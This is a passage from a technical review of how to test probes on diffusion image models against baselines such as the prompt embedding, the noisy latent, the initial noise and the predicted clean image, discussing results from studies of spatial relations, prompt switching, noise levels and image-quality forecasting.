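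An empty prompt is often available during generation too. Görgün, Sammani and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, describe classifier-free guidance, a common technique that estimates the noise once with the prompt and once without it, and then combines the estimates:

ε̂ = (1 + ω) · ε(x_t, t, c) − ω · ε(x_t, t, ∅)

Classifier-free guidance runs the model with and without the prompt at each step, and the guidance scale ω sets how strongly the prompt affects the image. A researcher could probe the pass without the prompt. Its activations contain no information about the prompt at the first step, and at later steps they contain only what the prompt's earlier effects on the latent reveal. If a probe detects a dog in this pass, it must be using the partly formed image, whereas in the pass with the prompt it could also be using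 the word "dog".

Mismatched prompts help separate information in the prompt from information in the image. Yiflach and colleagues inverted every training image twice, once with the correct relation in the prompt and once with a randomly chosen wrong one. They trained a classifier on both versions, using the true relation as the label, and then used it to steer FLUX.1-schnell, a fast diffusion transformer, towards the prompted layout. Objects were arranged correctly in 57% of the images, compared with 42.5% when they trained the classifier on correct prompts only.

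The relation word remained a useful clue, although the paper states that the mixture eliminates the leakage. The word was correct in half of the training examples, compared with a quarter for random guessing among the four relations. Pairing each image equally often with all four words would remove the clue.

A mismatched prompt changes the activations being probed. *Text-image Alignment for Diffusion-based Perception* (2023) prompted a model with words for objects that were not in the picture. "Bottle" attended strongly to the neck of a bird, and "cat" and "horse" to a dog. If a probe does worse with mismatched prompts, it may have relied on the prompt, or the wrong words may have disturbed how the denoiser processed the picture.

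A study that uses several images per prompt should keep all images of a prompt on the same side of the train-test split, as Braunstein and colleagues did. Otherwise a probe can learn to recognise each prompt and recall its label, even if the labels are random. This split only prevents memorisation, so a probe trained on bears and wolves can still use the prompt embedding to recognise an unseen tiger as dangerous.

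If the label depends on both the prompt and the image, conditional probing can measure what the activations add to the prompt embedding. If the label differs between positions, the baseline needs the position as an input alongside the prompt embedding, and it must be able to combine the two. The way diffusion transformers process words such as "above" shows why.

### From relation words to image positions

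In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan trained small transformers from scratch on 10,000 drawings of two coloured shapes, with captions such as "red square is above blue circle". Some models used T5 as a text encoder, and others used a table that gave each token a fixed random vector plus a position code. The random vectors don't encode the combined meaning of the words, so these denoisers had to learn to combine them. They did about as well as the models with T5. In the largest models, the relation was correct in 84% of images with random vectors and 81% with T5. Without the position code, it was correct in only 21%, because "red square above blue circle" and "blue circle above red square" then gave the denoiser the same set of vectors.

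In the random-vector model, two attention heads were mainly responsible for positioning objects. The first compares the vector for the relation word with the code for each image position. For "above", the match is strongest at the top of the image and weakens towards the bottom. From the first step, this head marks the positions where the first object should go. The second head, most active at steps 4 to 8 of 14, makes the marked positions attend to the word for that object's shape.

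Wang and colleagues tested the link by giving the second head only position codes and the first head's output. The second head attended to "square" at the marked positions, but only weakly without the marks. Disabling the first head's attention to the relation words cut the share of correct relations from 67% to 33%, while disabling other heads in the same way made almost no difference.

The phrase "visual decoder" leaves out this specific computation. A probe could be trained to predict whether each position will belong to the square. A linear baseline on the prompt embedding and the position code can't reverse its predictions when the prompt changes from "above" to "below", for the same reason as in the earlier example of the black dog and the white cat. The attention head can make this reversal because it multiplies the relation vector by the position code. A linear probe on the marked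 activations would therefore beat the baseline even though the image followed entirely from the prompt.

The models with T5 worked differently. T5 mixes information between words, so the vector for the second shape also contains the relation. Hiding the relation word from the denoiser had little effect, but hiding the second shape word lowered the accuracy for shapes and relations by 50%. A probe would easily find "above" in the vector for "above", but the denoiser hardly used that vector.

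To confirm where the spatial relation was encoded, Wang and colleagues edited the vector for the second shape. They subtracted the average contribution of "lower left" and added three times that of "lower right". The objects moved to match, and their shapes and colours did not change. The edit shows that the denoiser uses this information, which a probe alone could not show.

Relying on one vector made these models fragile. Adding "the" before the second object reduced the share of correct relations from 81% to 50% in the largest T5 model but barely changed it in the random-vector model. A probe trained on prompts without "the" might not have revealed this fragility.

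It is unclear how far these mechanisms apply to large models. PixArt-Sigma, a pretrained transformer, handled spatial relations reasonably well for only 8 of 30 object pairs. For the prompt it followed best, "A dog is on the left of a human", some of the spatial information came from the nouns, but most came from the relation word, unlike in the small T5 models.

### Changing the prompt during generation

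The prompt embedding stays the same at every step, but its influence on the picture changes. Görgün and colleagues measured this by starting with a prompt such as "a realistic photo of a person" and switching partway to "a realistic photo of an old person". A vision-language model then judged whether the person in the finished image was old. They repeated this for switches at every step, with 100 seeds each, for about 800 combinations of concept and context in five models. The result for each combination was a curve showing how often the change succeeded at each switch step.

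Style, weather, season and time of day had to be in the prompt early. Age and gender could change until about the middle of generation, and accessories could change even later. On a scale where generation runs from 1 to 0, adding an accessory succeeded at least half the time until 0.41 in Stable Diffusion XL and until 0.53 in Stable Diffusion 3.5. The same position on this scale can correspond to different amounts of noise in different models, so comparisons between models are harder to interpret than those between concepts.

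Context also affected how late a concept could be added. In Stable Diffusion XL, scrubs could be added later in denoising to a person in a hospital than to a person in a street. The partly formed image evidently limits what the same words can still change.

A concept can also appear without being in the prompt, as mountains often do with the prompt "a realistic photo of a landscape". Görgün and colleagues therefore discarded seeds that produced the concept under the original prompt. If too few seeds were left, they also steered the original generation away from the concept. These steps make it more likely that the new prompt caused the change, but the curves describe only images that would otherwise have lacked the concept.

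The reverse experiment switched the prompt from "old person" to "person". Removing a concept usually stopped working much earlier than adding one. This may be partly because "old" describes something the picture lacks, whereas "person" still accurately describes an old person and so does little to push the denoiser toward a younger face.

Prompt-switching experiments can show when the prompt still affects the picture, but probe accuracy can't. If the prompt changes from "young" to "old" very late in sampling, a probe may well detect "old", because the new prompt embedding enters the activations through cross-attention, even though the finished image shows a young person.

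As a test, a probing study could generate images of young and old people, switch the prompt to the opposite age for half of each group when it is too late to affect the image, and record activations after the switch. The current prompt would then be uncorrelated with the person's age, so any probe that still predicted age would have to be using the image.

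## Comparisons with the noisy input when the clean image is known

When researchers add noise to labelled photographs, the labels exist before the denoiser runs, and an empty prompt contains no information about them. Anything a probe learns about a photograph from the activations must therefore come from the noisy latent. A probe trained directly on that latent shows how accurately the labels can be predicted without the denoiser.

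### The same probe on the noisy latent

To run this control, one stores the noisy latent x_t and the activations it produces, then trains the same kind of probe on each, using the same images, labels, noise level and pooling. Each noise level needs its own pair of probes, because a probe trained on lightly noised latents can fail on heavily noised ones that still contain information about the label.

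Some studies average the activations over several noise draws for each photograph, which combines information from several noisy latents. The matching baseline averages those latents directly. With eight draws, this divides the standard deviation of the noise by √8, or about 2.8.

Pooling the latent and the activations in the same way can also make the baseline too weak. Averaging a Stable Diffusion latent over all positions leaves four numbers, while averaging a layer's activations leaves several hundred. Averaging the latent within blocks of 8 × 8 positions instead leaves 256 numbers, which form a coarse thumbnail of the picture.

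In a transformer, the input to the first block is a convenient baseline. *The Noise-Transmission Burden of Diffusion Network* (2026) treats this input as layer 0 and probes it just as it probes the outputs of the 12 blocks, although its probes predict the added noise instead of a label. Layer 0 also contains the position code, which a probe for depth could use to learn the average layout.

### Pixel inputs and DINOv2 inputs

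Liang, Kou and colleagues (2026) included an input baseline for one of the two kinds of input they studied in *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers*. They trained 12-block diffusion transformers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each model received 256 vectors of 768 numbers per image, which were either patches of pixels or the output of DINOv2, the predecessor of the DINOv3 encoder. For each kind of input, one model predicted the clean data x and another predicted the velocity x − ε.

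For the probes, they mixed each image x with noise ε as (1 − α)·x + α·ε, with α at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and did not give the denoiser the class. After each of the first 11 blocks, they scaled every token's activation vector to the same size and averaged the 256 vectors. They trained a separate linear classifier on these averages for each combination of block and noise level, using all 1.28 million training images in 40 passes, with fresh noise in each pass. The table gives the accuracy on 50,000 test images at the 11th block.

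| What the probe receives | 25% noise | 50% noise | 75% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel denoiser predicting the clean image | 25.32% | 27.54% | 22.82% |
| Pixel denoiser predicting velocity | 5.38% | 4.56% | 3.47% |
| DINOv2 denoiser predicting the clean features | 80.15% | 80.09% | 80.06% |
| DINOv2 denoiser predicting velocity | 81.09% | 81.07% | 80.93% |
| Noisy DINOv2 features, without a denoiser | 79.87% | 80.49% | 80.82% |

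At 50% noise, the probe on the velocity model was right 81.07% of the time with DINOv2 inputs and 4.56% with pixels. A probe on the noisy DINOv2 input alone scored 80.49%, so the gap between the two models does not show that only the DINOv2 model had learned to recognise objects. The denoiser added about 0.6 percentage points, which cut errors by 3%. At 75% noise it added 0.1 points. The model that predicted clean features scored below its own input at both noise levels, by 0.4 and 0.8 points.

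Even the gain of 0.6 points may not come from the denoiser. Liang and colleagues rescaled each activation vector before averaging, a nonlinear step that they didn't apply to the input vectors. The input probe's accuracy also rose with noise, from 79.37% with none to 80.82% at 75%. Noise can't add information about the class, but it may have reduced overfitting, much as a penalty on large weights does, or the smaller scale of the features may have changed how the probe trained. This rise of 1.45 points is more than twice the denoiser's apparent contribution. The standard deviation that Liang and colleagues report for the input probe at 50% noise, 0.07 points, covers only different noise draws on the test images, so it doesn't include this kind of variation.

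Noise did so little harm because averaging over 256 vectors divides its standard deviation by 16. At 50% noise, the average contains half of the clean signal plus noise with a standard deviation of about 0.03 per number. As in the earlier example of a 90% accurate probe on a very noisy latent, a signal spread over many parts can be detected even when noise hides it in each part.

*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) describes a similar result for a diffusion model trained on a language model's activations instead of images. Probes on the diffusion model scored about the same as probes on the original activations. The paper concludes that the concepts were already present in the original activations, "leaving little headroom" for the diffusion model.

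### The two pixel models

Liang and colleagues don't report an input baseline for pixels. However, both pixel models received the same noisy images, so the 23-point difference between them at 50% noise must come from what the networks learned.

Their explanation is that the velocity contains the noise, so a model that predicts it has to carry the noise of every patch through all its blocks to the output. They call this requirement residual-stream burden. Clean patches vary mostly in a few ways, such as overall brightness, and 8 of 768 directions account for 90% of their variance. Reaching 90% for the velocity takes 668 directions. A model that predicts the clean image can therefore ignore most directions from the start. The first layer of the clean-image model gave 0.04% of its total gain to the 64 directions in which clean patches vary least, compared with 7.0% in the velocity model.

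To test this, Liang and colleagues rescaled the patches so that clean ones varied equally in every direction. The rescaling is reversible, yet the clean-image model then generated much worse pictures, and probes on it did poorly. Its Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far generated images are from real ones, rose from 10 to 133. An input baseline would have been useful here too, because they added the noise after rescaling. By then the brightness of a patch no longer varied much more than its fine detail, so the same amount of noise hid more of the picture's broad shapes.

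The pixel velocity model, which had a low probe score, also largely failed at generating images, with an FID of 140. Liang and colleagues built another velocity model in which separate parts of a wider internal state carried the noise of smaller patches. Its FID was 8, and the probe's accuracy at 50% noise rose to 27.81%, about the same as for the clean-image model. A pixel model that predicts velocity can therefore still represent object classes in a form that a linear probe can read.

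### Why accuracy often peaks at an intermediate noise level

The probe on the pixel model that predicted clean images was more accurate at 50% noise than at 25% or 75%. Li, Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in several diffusion models in *Understanding Representation Dynamics of Diffusion Models via Low-Dimensional Modeling*. The table gives some of their results for two collections of small photographs. σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the noisy image x_0 + σ·ε.

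| Noise σ | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | TinyImageNet (200 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 93.72% | 32.17% |
| 0.060 | 95.20% | 43.09% |
| 0.140 | 94.11% | 53.58% |
| 0.585 | 85.25% | 42.13% |
| 1.923 | 56.21% | 15.10% |

Adding more noise to a lightly noised image produces a heavily noised one, so the input's information about the label can only fall as σ rises. The improvement in probe accuracy at low noise must therefore come from the network's processing or from the way the probe learns. The DINOv2 input baseline shows that the way the probe learns can raise accuracy, but the gain there was only about 1.5 points, while accuracy on TinyImageNet rose by 21 points. The decline at high noise is harder to explain because the input loses information and the network's processing may also change.

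Li and colleagues analysed a simplified model in which images of each class vary mainly along their own set of directions:

x_0 = U_k · a + δ · Ũ_k · e

U_k contains the directions for class k, and Ũ_k contains those for all the other classes. The entries of a and e are independent standard normal variables, and δ is small. An image therefore varies strongly along its own class's directions and weakly along the others. The weak variation represents detail such as the background.

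The best possible denoiser estimates the probability of each class from the noisy image and shrinks the coordinates accordingly. If one class has probability 1, the denoiser multiplies the coordinates along that class's directions by 1/(1 + σ²) and the others by δ²/(δ² + σ²). With δ = 0.2 and σ = 0.5, it keeps 80% of the first and 14% of the second, so noise makes it suppress detail unrelated to the class.

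As a measure of quality, Li and colleagues used a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR): the power of the denoiser's output along the correct class's directions, divided by its power along all the others. Their main result is the approximation

SNR ≈ C_t / (K − 1) · [ (1 + (σ²/δ²) · h(w⁺)) / (1 + (σ²/δ²) · h(w⁻)) ]²

where h(w) = (1 − δ²)·w + δ², K is the number of classes, w⁺ is the average probability the denoiser gives to the correct class, and w⁻ is the average for a wrong one. At low noise, w⁺ is near 1 and w⁻ near 0, so the bracket grows with σ. At high noise the denoiser can't identify the class, both probabilities approach 1/K, and the bracket returns to 1.

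Li and colleagues describe C_t as a steadily falling factor with little effect on the curve's shape. But it is informative about the input. In their model,

C_t = (1 + σ²) / (δ² + σ²)

and C_t / (K − 1) is exactly the SNR of the noisy image before denoising. The formula therefore separates the loss in the input from the denoiser's contribution, which is the squared bracket. With two classes, δ = 0.2 and a denoiser that remains certain of the class, raising σ from 0 to 0.5 lowers the input's SNR from 25 to 4.3 but raises the output's from 25 to 145.

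Experiments with trained networks also suggest that the rise in probe accuracy at low noise depends on what the network has learned. Li and colleagues trained U-Nets on between 256 and 32,768 CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy peaked at an intermediate noise level when there were many training images, but fell steadily as noise increased when there were few. With 4,096 images, the peak appeared early in training and disappeared as the network began to reproduce its training images.

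Features may be poor at very low noise partly because a denoiser can almost copy its input. When Li and colleagues trained one at a single noise level of σ = 0.002, a probe on its features reached 32.3% on CIFAR-10. Adding two higher noise levels to the training raised this to 58.6%.

To test whether lost information causes probe accuracy to decline after its peak, researchers gave the networks clean images while setting the noise level as if the images were noisy. Accuracy still peaked at an intermediate setting. Because the whole image was available at every setting, missing information can't be the only cause of the decline. However, the networks had never seen such combinations in training, which could also have lowered accuracy.

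Stracke and colleagues compared clean and noisy inputs to Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the task of matching corresponding points between images. Accuracy peaked lower and fell faster with clean inputs, so the activations were less useful even though the input contained more information.

The peak also depends on how easily a linear probe can distinguish the classes in the input. In a simulation by Li and colleagues with well-separated classes, probe accuracy fell from 100% at σ = 0.03 to 52.6% at σ = 1.49, with no initial rise. A linear probe could already distinguish these classes in the raw data, so the denoiser could do little to improve accuracy. The DINOv2 models of Liang and colleagues are similar in this respect, and their accuracy barely changed with noise.

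### Depth probes on noisy and clean images

CleanDIFT, a method developed by Stracke and colleagues, offers another way to separate noise in the input from the network's processing. They fine-tuned a copy of Stable Diffusion for 400 steps to take a clean image and no noise level as input. Small networks called projection heads converted the copy's activations to a chosen noise level t. The converted activations were trained to match the original model's activations for the same image with noise at that level. They therefore imitate the original's processing at level t but are computed from a clean image.

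Stracke and colleagues trained linear probes to predict depth in photographs of rooms. The error was lowest at t = 299 with the original model's activations and at t = 499 with the projected activations. On Stable Diffusion's schedule, the latent is about 0.77·x_0 + 0.64·ε at t = 299 and 0.53·x_0 + 0.85·ε at t = 499. The probe results suggest that the processing at t = 499 suits depth better, but that in the original model the added noise outweighs the benefit.

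Above 499, the projected activations also became less useful, though they declined much less than the original model's. The copy still received the whole clean image, but the projection heads had learned to imitate activations computed from very noisy latents, which contain little fine detail. The heads may have learned to discard detail that the original model never received, so the decline can still be attributed partly to lost information.

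At its best noise level, the original network had a depth RMSE of 0.469 metres, compared with 0.444 for the fine-tuned copy without projection heads. Probes trained on the original's noisy activations reached 0.453 when applied to the copy without retraining. Most of the improvement therefore required no new probe, which suggests that the two networks represent depth in similar directions and that the main difference is that the copy's activations are less noisy.

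None of these comparisons includes a probe on the latent itself, so they don't show how much depth information a probe could read before the denoiser ran. In the 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, depth was hard to read from the autoencoder's activations even when the latent was fully denoised, so the denoiser probably contributes a good deal of that information.

The best noise level varies between tasks. Stracke and colleagues found that it was about 100 for labelling the objects in a picture, much lower than for depth. In *Diffusion Representations for Fine-Grained Image Classification* (2026), accuracy at classifying plankton peaked at t = 25 and dropped sharply at higher levels. *Abra* (2026) reports a peak at about 0.7 on its own timestep scale for ImageNet classes. Loss of information from the input could explain some of these differences, because noise hides the fine structure of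 plankton sooner than the layout of a room. Probes on the noisy latents would test this. If their accuracy on plankton falls at the same noise level as the accuracy of probes on the activations, the lost information is a likely cause. If it is still flat there and well above chance, the network's processing is the better explanation.

### How the latent space changes the baseline

Stable Diffusion's autoencoder was trained to reconstruct images, so its latents are hard to separate by content with a linear probe. In *Rethinking Generative Image Compression at Extremely Low Bitrates* (2026), a linear ImageNet classifier did very poorly on the flattened latent of Stable Diffusion 2.1 and much better on features from pretrained encoders such as DINOv2 and CLIP.

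The latents contain most of the information about the class, because the decoder can turn them back into recognisable photographs. With such a low baseline, the difference between the latents and the activations includes all the ordinary visual processing needed to recognise an object. The denoiser does contribute this processing, but a good image classifier applied to the decoded latent could do the same.

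A linear probe on averaged pixel patches would probably also score low. If so, most of the 27.54% for the pixel model that predicted clean images came from the model's own processing, while the velocity model's 4.56% could be close to what a probe would score on its input alone.

The baseline is much higher for features from pretrained encoders, but it depends on the layer. *Super-Resolution in The Right Latent Space* (2026) measured an ImageNet accuracy of 6.5% at the first layer of a large DINOv3 encoder and 83.6% at the last of its 24 layers. Over the same layers, the quality of images reconstructed from the features fell from 40.95 to 28.09 decibels because the later layers kept less pixel detail.

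Combining layers can preserve more detail while barely lowering the baseline. In *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026), a probe scored 85.39% on the last layer of DINOv3 and 85.24% on a combination of 23 layers. A denoiser trained on either would receive inputs from which the class was already easy to predict.

Published accuracies for these features aren't always suitable baselines. *Geometric Autoencoder for Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that some earlier studies joined the averaged latents to DINO's class token, a separate vector that summarises the whole image. If the denoiser never receives that vector, including it makes the baseline too high. Liang and colleagues left it out and measured 79.37% for clean DINOv2 features. *DINO-Tok* (2025) lists 84.5% for an autoencoder based on a DINOv2 encoder of the same size, measured with a different probing procedure. These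 two figures differ by about 5.1 points, whereas the denoiser appeared to add 0.6, so a baseline taken from another paper could easily reverse the conclusion.

Depth can also be easier to read from pretrained features than from a denoiser's activations. In the comparison by Stracke and colleagues, a linear probe for depth had an RMSE of 0.344 on the largest DINOv2 encoder and 0.469 on Stable Diffusion. A depth probe could therefore be very accurate at every layer of a denoiser trained on those features, even if the denoiser itself computed no depth.

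More noise gives such a denoiser more to remove, but averaging over the whole image can hide its contribution. At 75% noise, for example, the input baseline still reaches 80.82%. A probe that predicts a label for each position from the vector at that position would be a harder test. Without averaging, the noise at each position isn't reduced, and the denoiser could improve on its input by using information from neighbouring positions.

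## Forecasting the finished image during generation

When a model generates an image from scratch, only the first noisy latent is independent of the denoiser's earlier outputs. If a probe can predict a property of the finished image from a later latent, the denoiser may have computed that property in an earlier pass.

Only the latent passes from one step to the next. The network recomputes its activations at each step, so they affect the picture only through the noise estimate. This effect is small at first. On Stable Diffusion's schedule, the first of 50 steps changes the latent by about 0.009 times the predicted picture. After ten steps, the latent contains the picture at about 0.19 of its full strength.

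### The predicted clean image

The denoiser's noise estimate ε̂ implies an estimate of the finished picture. Solving the mixing formula for the clean latent, with ε̂ in place of the true noise, gives the predicted clean image:

x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1 − ā_t) · ε̂) / √ā_t

Models such as FLUX use the mixture x_t = (1 − t) · x_0 + t · ε, with t between 0 and 1, and predict the difference v = ε − x_0. Their estimate of x_0 is therefore x̂_0 = x_t − t · v̂.

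Decoding x_t directly, as Chen and colleagues did before running MiDaS on the early steps, produces a noisy image. Decoding x̂_0 produces the network's current estimate of the image, with the predicted noise removed. Because the network is trained to minimise squared error, its ideal estimate is the average of all clean latents that could have produced x_t, weighted by their probability. If a dog could be on either side of the image, this average contains a faint dog on both. A deterministic sampler still ends with one image, and a probe might detect from the activations which one it will be before the average shows it. That would be a notable finding because training doesn't directly reward a denoiser for predicting the sampler's final image.

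To test whether the activations contain information that the network's current guess at the finished image, x̂_0, does not yet show, one can train the same kind of probe on both. If the activations give better predictions, they contain such information. If the predictions are equally good, the probe on the activations may only be recovering what is already visible in x̂_0. The network could still have computed the property, because x̂_0 is one of its outputs and not an input baseline.

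Looking at the decoded x̂_0, or running an ordinary image classifier on it, is a weaker test than training a probe on x̂_0. At the noisiest level, the formula multiplies any error in ε̂ by about 15, so x̂_0 can look meaningless to a person even when a probe trained on thousands of examples would find a pattern. Classifier-free guidance also complicates the comparison because its combined noise estimate overshoots the average, so a study should state which estimate it used to compute x̂_0.

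### Layout in the initial noise

Ban and colleagues trained an object detector on initial noise and showed that part of the layout is predictable before the denoiser runs. They also tested whether the noise causes the layout, by cutting out the patches that attracted objects most reliably and pasting them into other noise arrays. An object appeared at the new location in 44.5% of attempts, compared with 8.5% when they filled the same area with fresh noise of the same mean and variance. Artificial patches of noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1 attracted an object in 90.0% of attempts.

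That last result affects the choice of baseline, because a linear probe on the raw noise can't detect a patch with unusually large values. Such a patch has as many large negative numbers as large positive ones. A small convolutional network can detect it, as can a probe that also receives the squares of the numbers.

For prompts that asked for an object on the left or right, Ban and colleagues redrew the initial noise until the detector's strongest patch was on the requested side. This raised the share of correctly placed objects from 57.08% to 83.64%.

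*Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that the noise also affects how many objects appear. The researchers fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 synthetic pictures containing 1 to 50 copies of a simple drawing, then combined 100 noise arrays with 3,000 counting prompts. Each noise array tended to produce a particular number of objects. When the prompts asked for 30 to 50, about half of the images clustered around such numbers, and objects from the same noise appeared in nearly the same places under different prompts. The researchers then trained the model with noise weakened inside the boxes where objects belonged, which raised the share of images with exactly the right number from 20.0% to 85.3%. This shows that a model can readily learn to use a layout in the noise, but ordinary random noise never contains such clear boxes. Fine-tuning also strengthened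 the dependence on noise, so the tendency toward particular numbers may be weaker in the original model.

An initial-noise baseline is a probe that predicts the final label from x_T, usually together with the prompt. Repeating it with the noise arrays shuffled between images shows how much of its score comes from average layout. At the first step, x_T is also the noisy latent, so the initial-noise and noisy-latent baselines are the same. At later steps, the gap between probes on x_T and on x_t measures how much easier the earlier passes have made it to predict the label. If the sampler adds fresh noise at each step, this gap also includes the effect of that noise. The gap between probes on x_t and on the activations measures what the current pass adds.

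### Comparisons in four studies

Four recent studies predict properties of an image or video from a network's activations during generation or inversion. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) predicts where objects will appear. *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Guo, Wei and Jing, 2026) predicts the scores that automatic evaluators would give the finished image, using a method named Probe-Select. *Diffusion Probe* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also predicts such scores. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026) tests whether video generators distinguish physically possible events from impossible ones.

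| Study | Prompt only | Initial noise | Noisy latent | Predicted clean image | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tinaz and colleagues | No, but used a pass without the prompt | No | No | Judged by eye | No |
| Guo and colleagues | No | No | No | Scored by an existing evaluator | No |
| Cui and colleagues | No | No | No | No | No |
| Esmati and colleagues | No | No | Clean latent only | No | No |

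### Object positions at the first step

Tinaz and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 sampling steps. They trained sparse autoencoders on the changes that three cross-attention blocks make to the activations, and obtained 5,120 features from each. To name these features, they generated images from 40,000 prompts and labelled the objects with existing detection and segmentation networks. They gave a feature an object's name if the area where the feature was active overlapped enough with the object. For 5,000 new prompts, they used the named features to predict a mask for every noun in the prompt.

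Tinaz and colleagues scored the predicted masks by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true masks divided by the area covered by either. At the first step, masks predicted from bottleneck features reached an IoU of about 0.26. Accuracy had levelled off by the middle of generation. They concluded that the rough composition emerges before the first step is complete.

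An IoU of 0.26 is hard to judge without a baseline. Marking every pixel gives an IoU equal to the share of the picture that the object covers, so it would also score 0.26 if the objects covered 26% of the picture on average. The paper doesn't report this average. In its main example, men on a dirt road with palm trees behind them, the predicted masks differ between objects, so the method does more than mark every pixel. But average layout could still account for much of the score. Some features were active only in certain corners or along certain edges, whatever the picture showed. If a feature tied to the top edge were labeled "sky", it would predict many skies correctly without any information about the particular image.

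Coarse layout was also readable, although less accurately, from the first-step activations of the pass without the prompt. Only the initial noise differs between images in that pass, so any information about layout beyond the average came from the noise. A detector trained on the noise and the nouns in the prompt would show how much the denoiser's first pass adds.

Tinaz and colleagues state that the predicted clean image contains no visual clues about the final scene at this point. They judged this by eye and didn't train a probe on the predicted image. The activations may therefore contain layout information that the predicted image doesn't yet contain, or the predicted image may contain the same layout in a form that people can't see.

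They also edited the activations to move objects into a chosen quarter of the picture. When the edits were made at the start of generation, the object's centre ended up in the chosen quarter 80% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Edits made halfway through succeeded 35% of the time, and those made at the end 23%. This fits the finding of Chen and colleagues that layout is easiest to change early. However, the early edits used a strength setting of 4,000 and the middle ones 400, which could explain part of the difference. Moving a dog with a strong "dog" signal also shows only that later layers respond to such a signal, not that the much weaker pattern already present at the first step decides where the dog goes.

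### Quality scores

Before forecasting an image's quality, it helps to know how much it depends on the prompt. In *Naïve PAINE*, Kim, Thai and colleagues (2026) generated 20 images for each of 50 prompts, using the same 20 noise arrays for every prompt. They scored the images with PickScore, a network trained to predict which pictures people prefer. The average score varied greatly between prompts, and noise arrays that scored well with one prompt were hardly more likely than the others to score well with another prompt.

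A forecast of an image's score can be accurate just because it reflects how difficult the prompt is. If 70% of the variance in the score lies between prompts, a predictor that outputs each prompt's average score has a correlation of √0.7, about 0.84, with the scores of individual images. It would be useless for choosing between seeds, because it gives every seed for a prompt the same score.

Guo and colleagues generated five images for each of 100,000 captions with each of four models. Their probe is a small nonlinear neural network that receives the activations of one layer, plus the prompt embedding for scores that depend on the prompt. When generation was 20% complete, its predictions for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large had a rank correlation of 0.99 with ImageReward, another model of human preferences, and 0.98 with BLIP-ITM, which estimates whether an image matches its caption. For six other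 evaluators, the correlations were between 0.70 and 0.84.

It is unclear how much of this came from the prompt. The training includes a term that makes the probe's internal vector for an image resemble the embedding of its prompt. When Guo and colleagues removed this term for FLUX.1-dev, the correlation with ImageReward fell from 0.99 to 0.66. They conclude that a probe needs information about the prompt to predict scores that depend on it. But the same drop would occur if the probe predicted scores mainly by recognising prompts. Probes trained on one model also worked on the others, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.98. The models may represent layout similarly, as Guo and colleagues suggest, or the probes may have relied on the captions, which were the same for all four models.

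When generation was 5% complete, the correlation with ImageReward was only 0.29, which seems to be evidence that the prompt alone isn't enough for a correlation of 0.8. The probe already had the prompt embedding, so if the prompt were enough, a probe trained for that stage should have reached 0.8. However, it is uncertain whether this probe was trained for that stage. The paper describes storing activations from 20% to 60% of the way through generation, although it elsewhere mentions training at 10%. If the probe wasn't trained on such early activations, they may have disrupted predictions it could otherwise have made from the prompt.

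Selecting seeds is a better test, since a predictor that uses only the prompt can't gain anything from it. Guo and colleagues started five images per caption and finished only the one with the best forecast at 20%. The average ImageReward score rose from 0.49 to 1.59 with Stable Diffusion 2 and from 0.92 to 1.79 with FLUX.1-dev, so the probe must distinguish between seeds. The size of the gain is less certain. In another experiment with FLUX.1-dev, choosing the best of ten raised the score only from about 0.95 to 1.36, and choosing the best of 100 raised it to 1.45. More candidates should give a larger gain, and the captions probably don't explain the difference, because the starting scores were similar.

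Guo and colleagues tested the predicted clean image, x̂_0, by decoding it 20% of the way through generation and scoring it with BLIP-ITM. Those scores had a correlation of about 0.52 with the final score, far below the probe's 0.98. This shows that their probe is more useful than scoring an unfinished image with a standard evaluator, which, as they point out, is trained on finished images. Showing that the activations contain information missing from x̂_0 would require a comparison with a probe that has the same architecture and training but takes x̂_0 as input.

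Cui and colleagues noticed that the cross-attention map for a word was often diffuse when the object it named later came out badly or was missing. They trained a small convolutional network on maps from 15,000 prompts to predict ImageReward scores. For FLUX.1-dev with 25 sampling steps, the rank correlation was 0.52 at step 1, 0.76 at step 5 and 0.79 at step 10. *Boosting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Core Token Attention-Based Seed Selection* (2026) similarly uses early attention to a prompt's most important words to discard bad seeds.

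Two features of the study make these correlations hard to interpret. Cui and colleagues deliberately chose test images with a wide range of scores, which raises the correlation even if the forecasts are no more precise. Suppose each forecast equals the true score plus an error with standard deviation e. If the scores have standard deviation s, the correlation is

r = s / √(s² + e²)

When s equals e, r is 0.71, and it rises to 0.89 when s is twice e. The maps depend on the prompt as well as the image, so the network could recognise prompts that tend to go wrong.

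Despite its overall correlation of 0.76, the forecast seems to have been poor at telling one seed from another. Choosing the best of ten seeds at step 5 raised the average ImageReward score from 0.71 to 0.82 for Stable Diffusion XL, but only from 1.02 to 1.06 for FLUX.1-dev. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, choosing from ten FLUX images raised the score by about 0.41, so scores for images from the same caption evidently differ by much more than 0.04. Differences in image size, sampling steps and captions may account for part of the gap between the two FLUX results.

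In *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation*, Kim and Mills (2026) make a comparison that both studies lack. They trained three kinds of predictor and used each to choose the initial noise. One uses a few statistics for each word, taken from the first cross-attention map that the diffusion model computes. The other two use only the prompt embedding and the noise, without running the diffusion model. These two produced larger average gains and took less computing time. So at the first step, the attention maps were no better than the inputs for choosing the noise, although the statistics leave out where in the picture each word received attention. Deeper layers or later steps might still have an advantage.

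Someone who only wants good pictures needn't care where a forecast gets its information. What matters is the improvement for a given amount of computation. If a user starts N images, runs each for a fraction η of the steps and finishes the best K, the cost relative to finishing all of them is

η + (1 − η) · K / N

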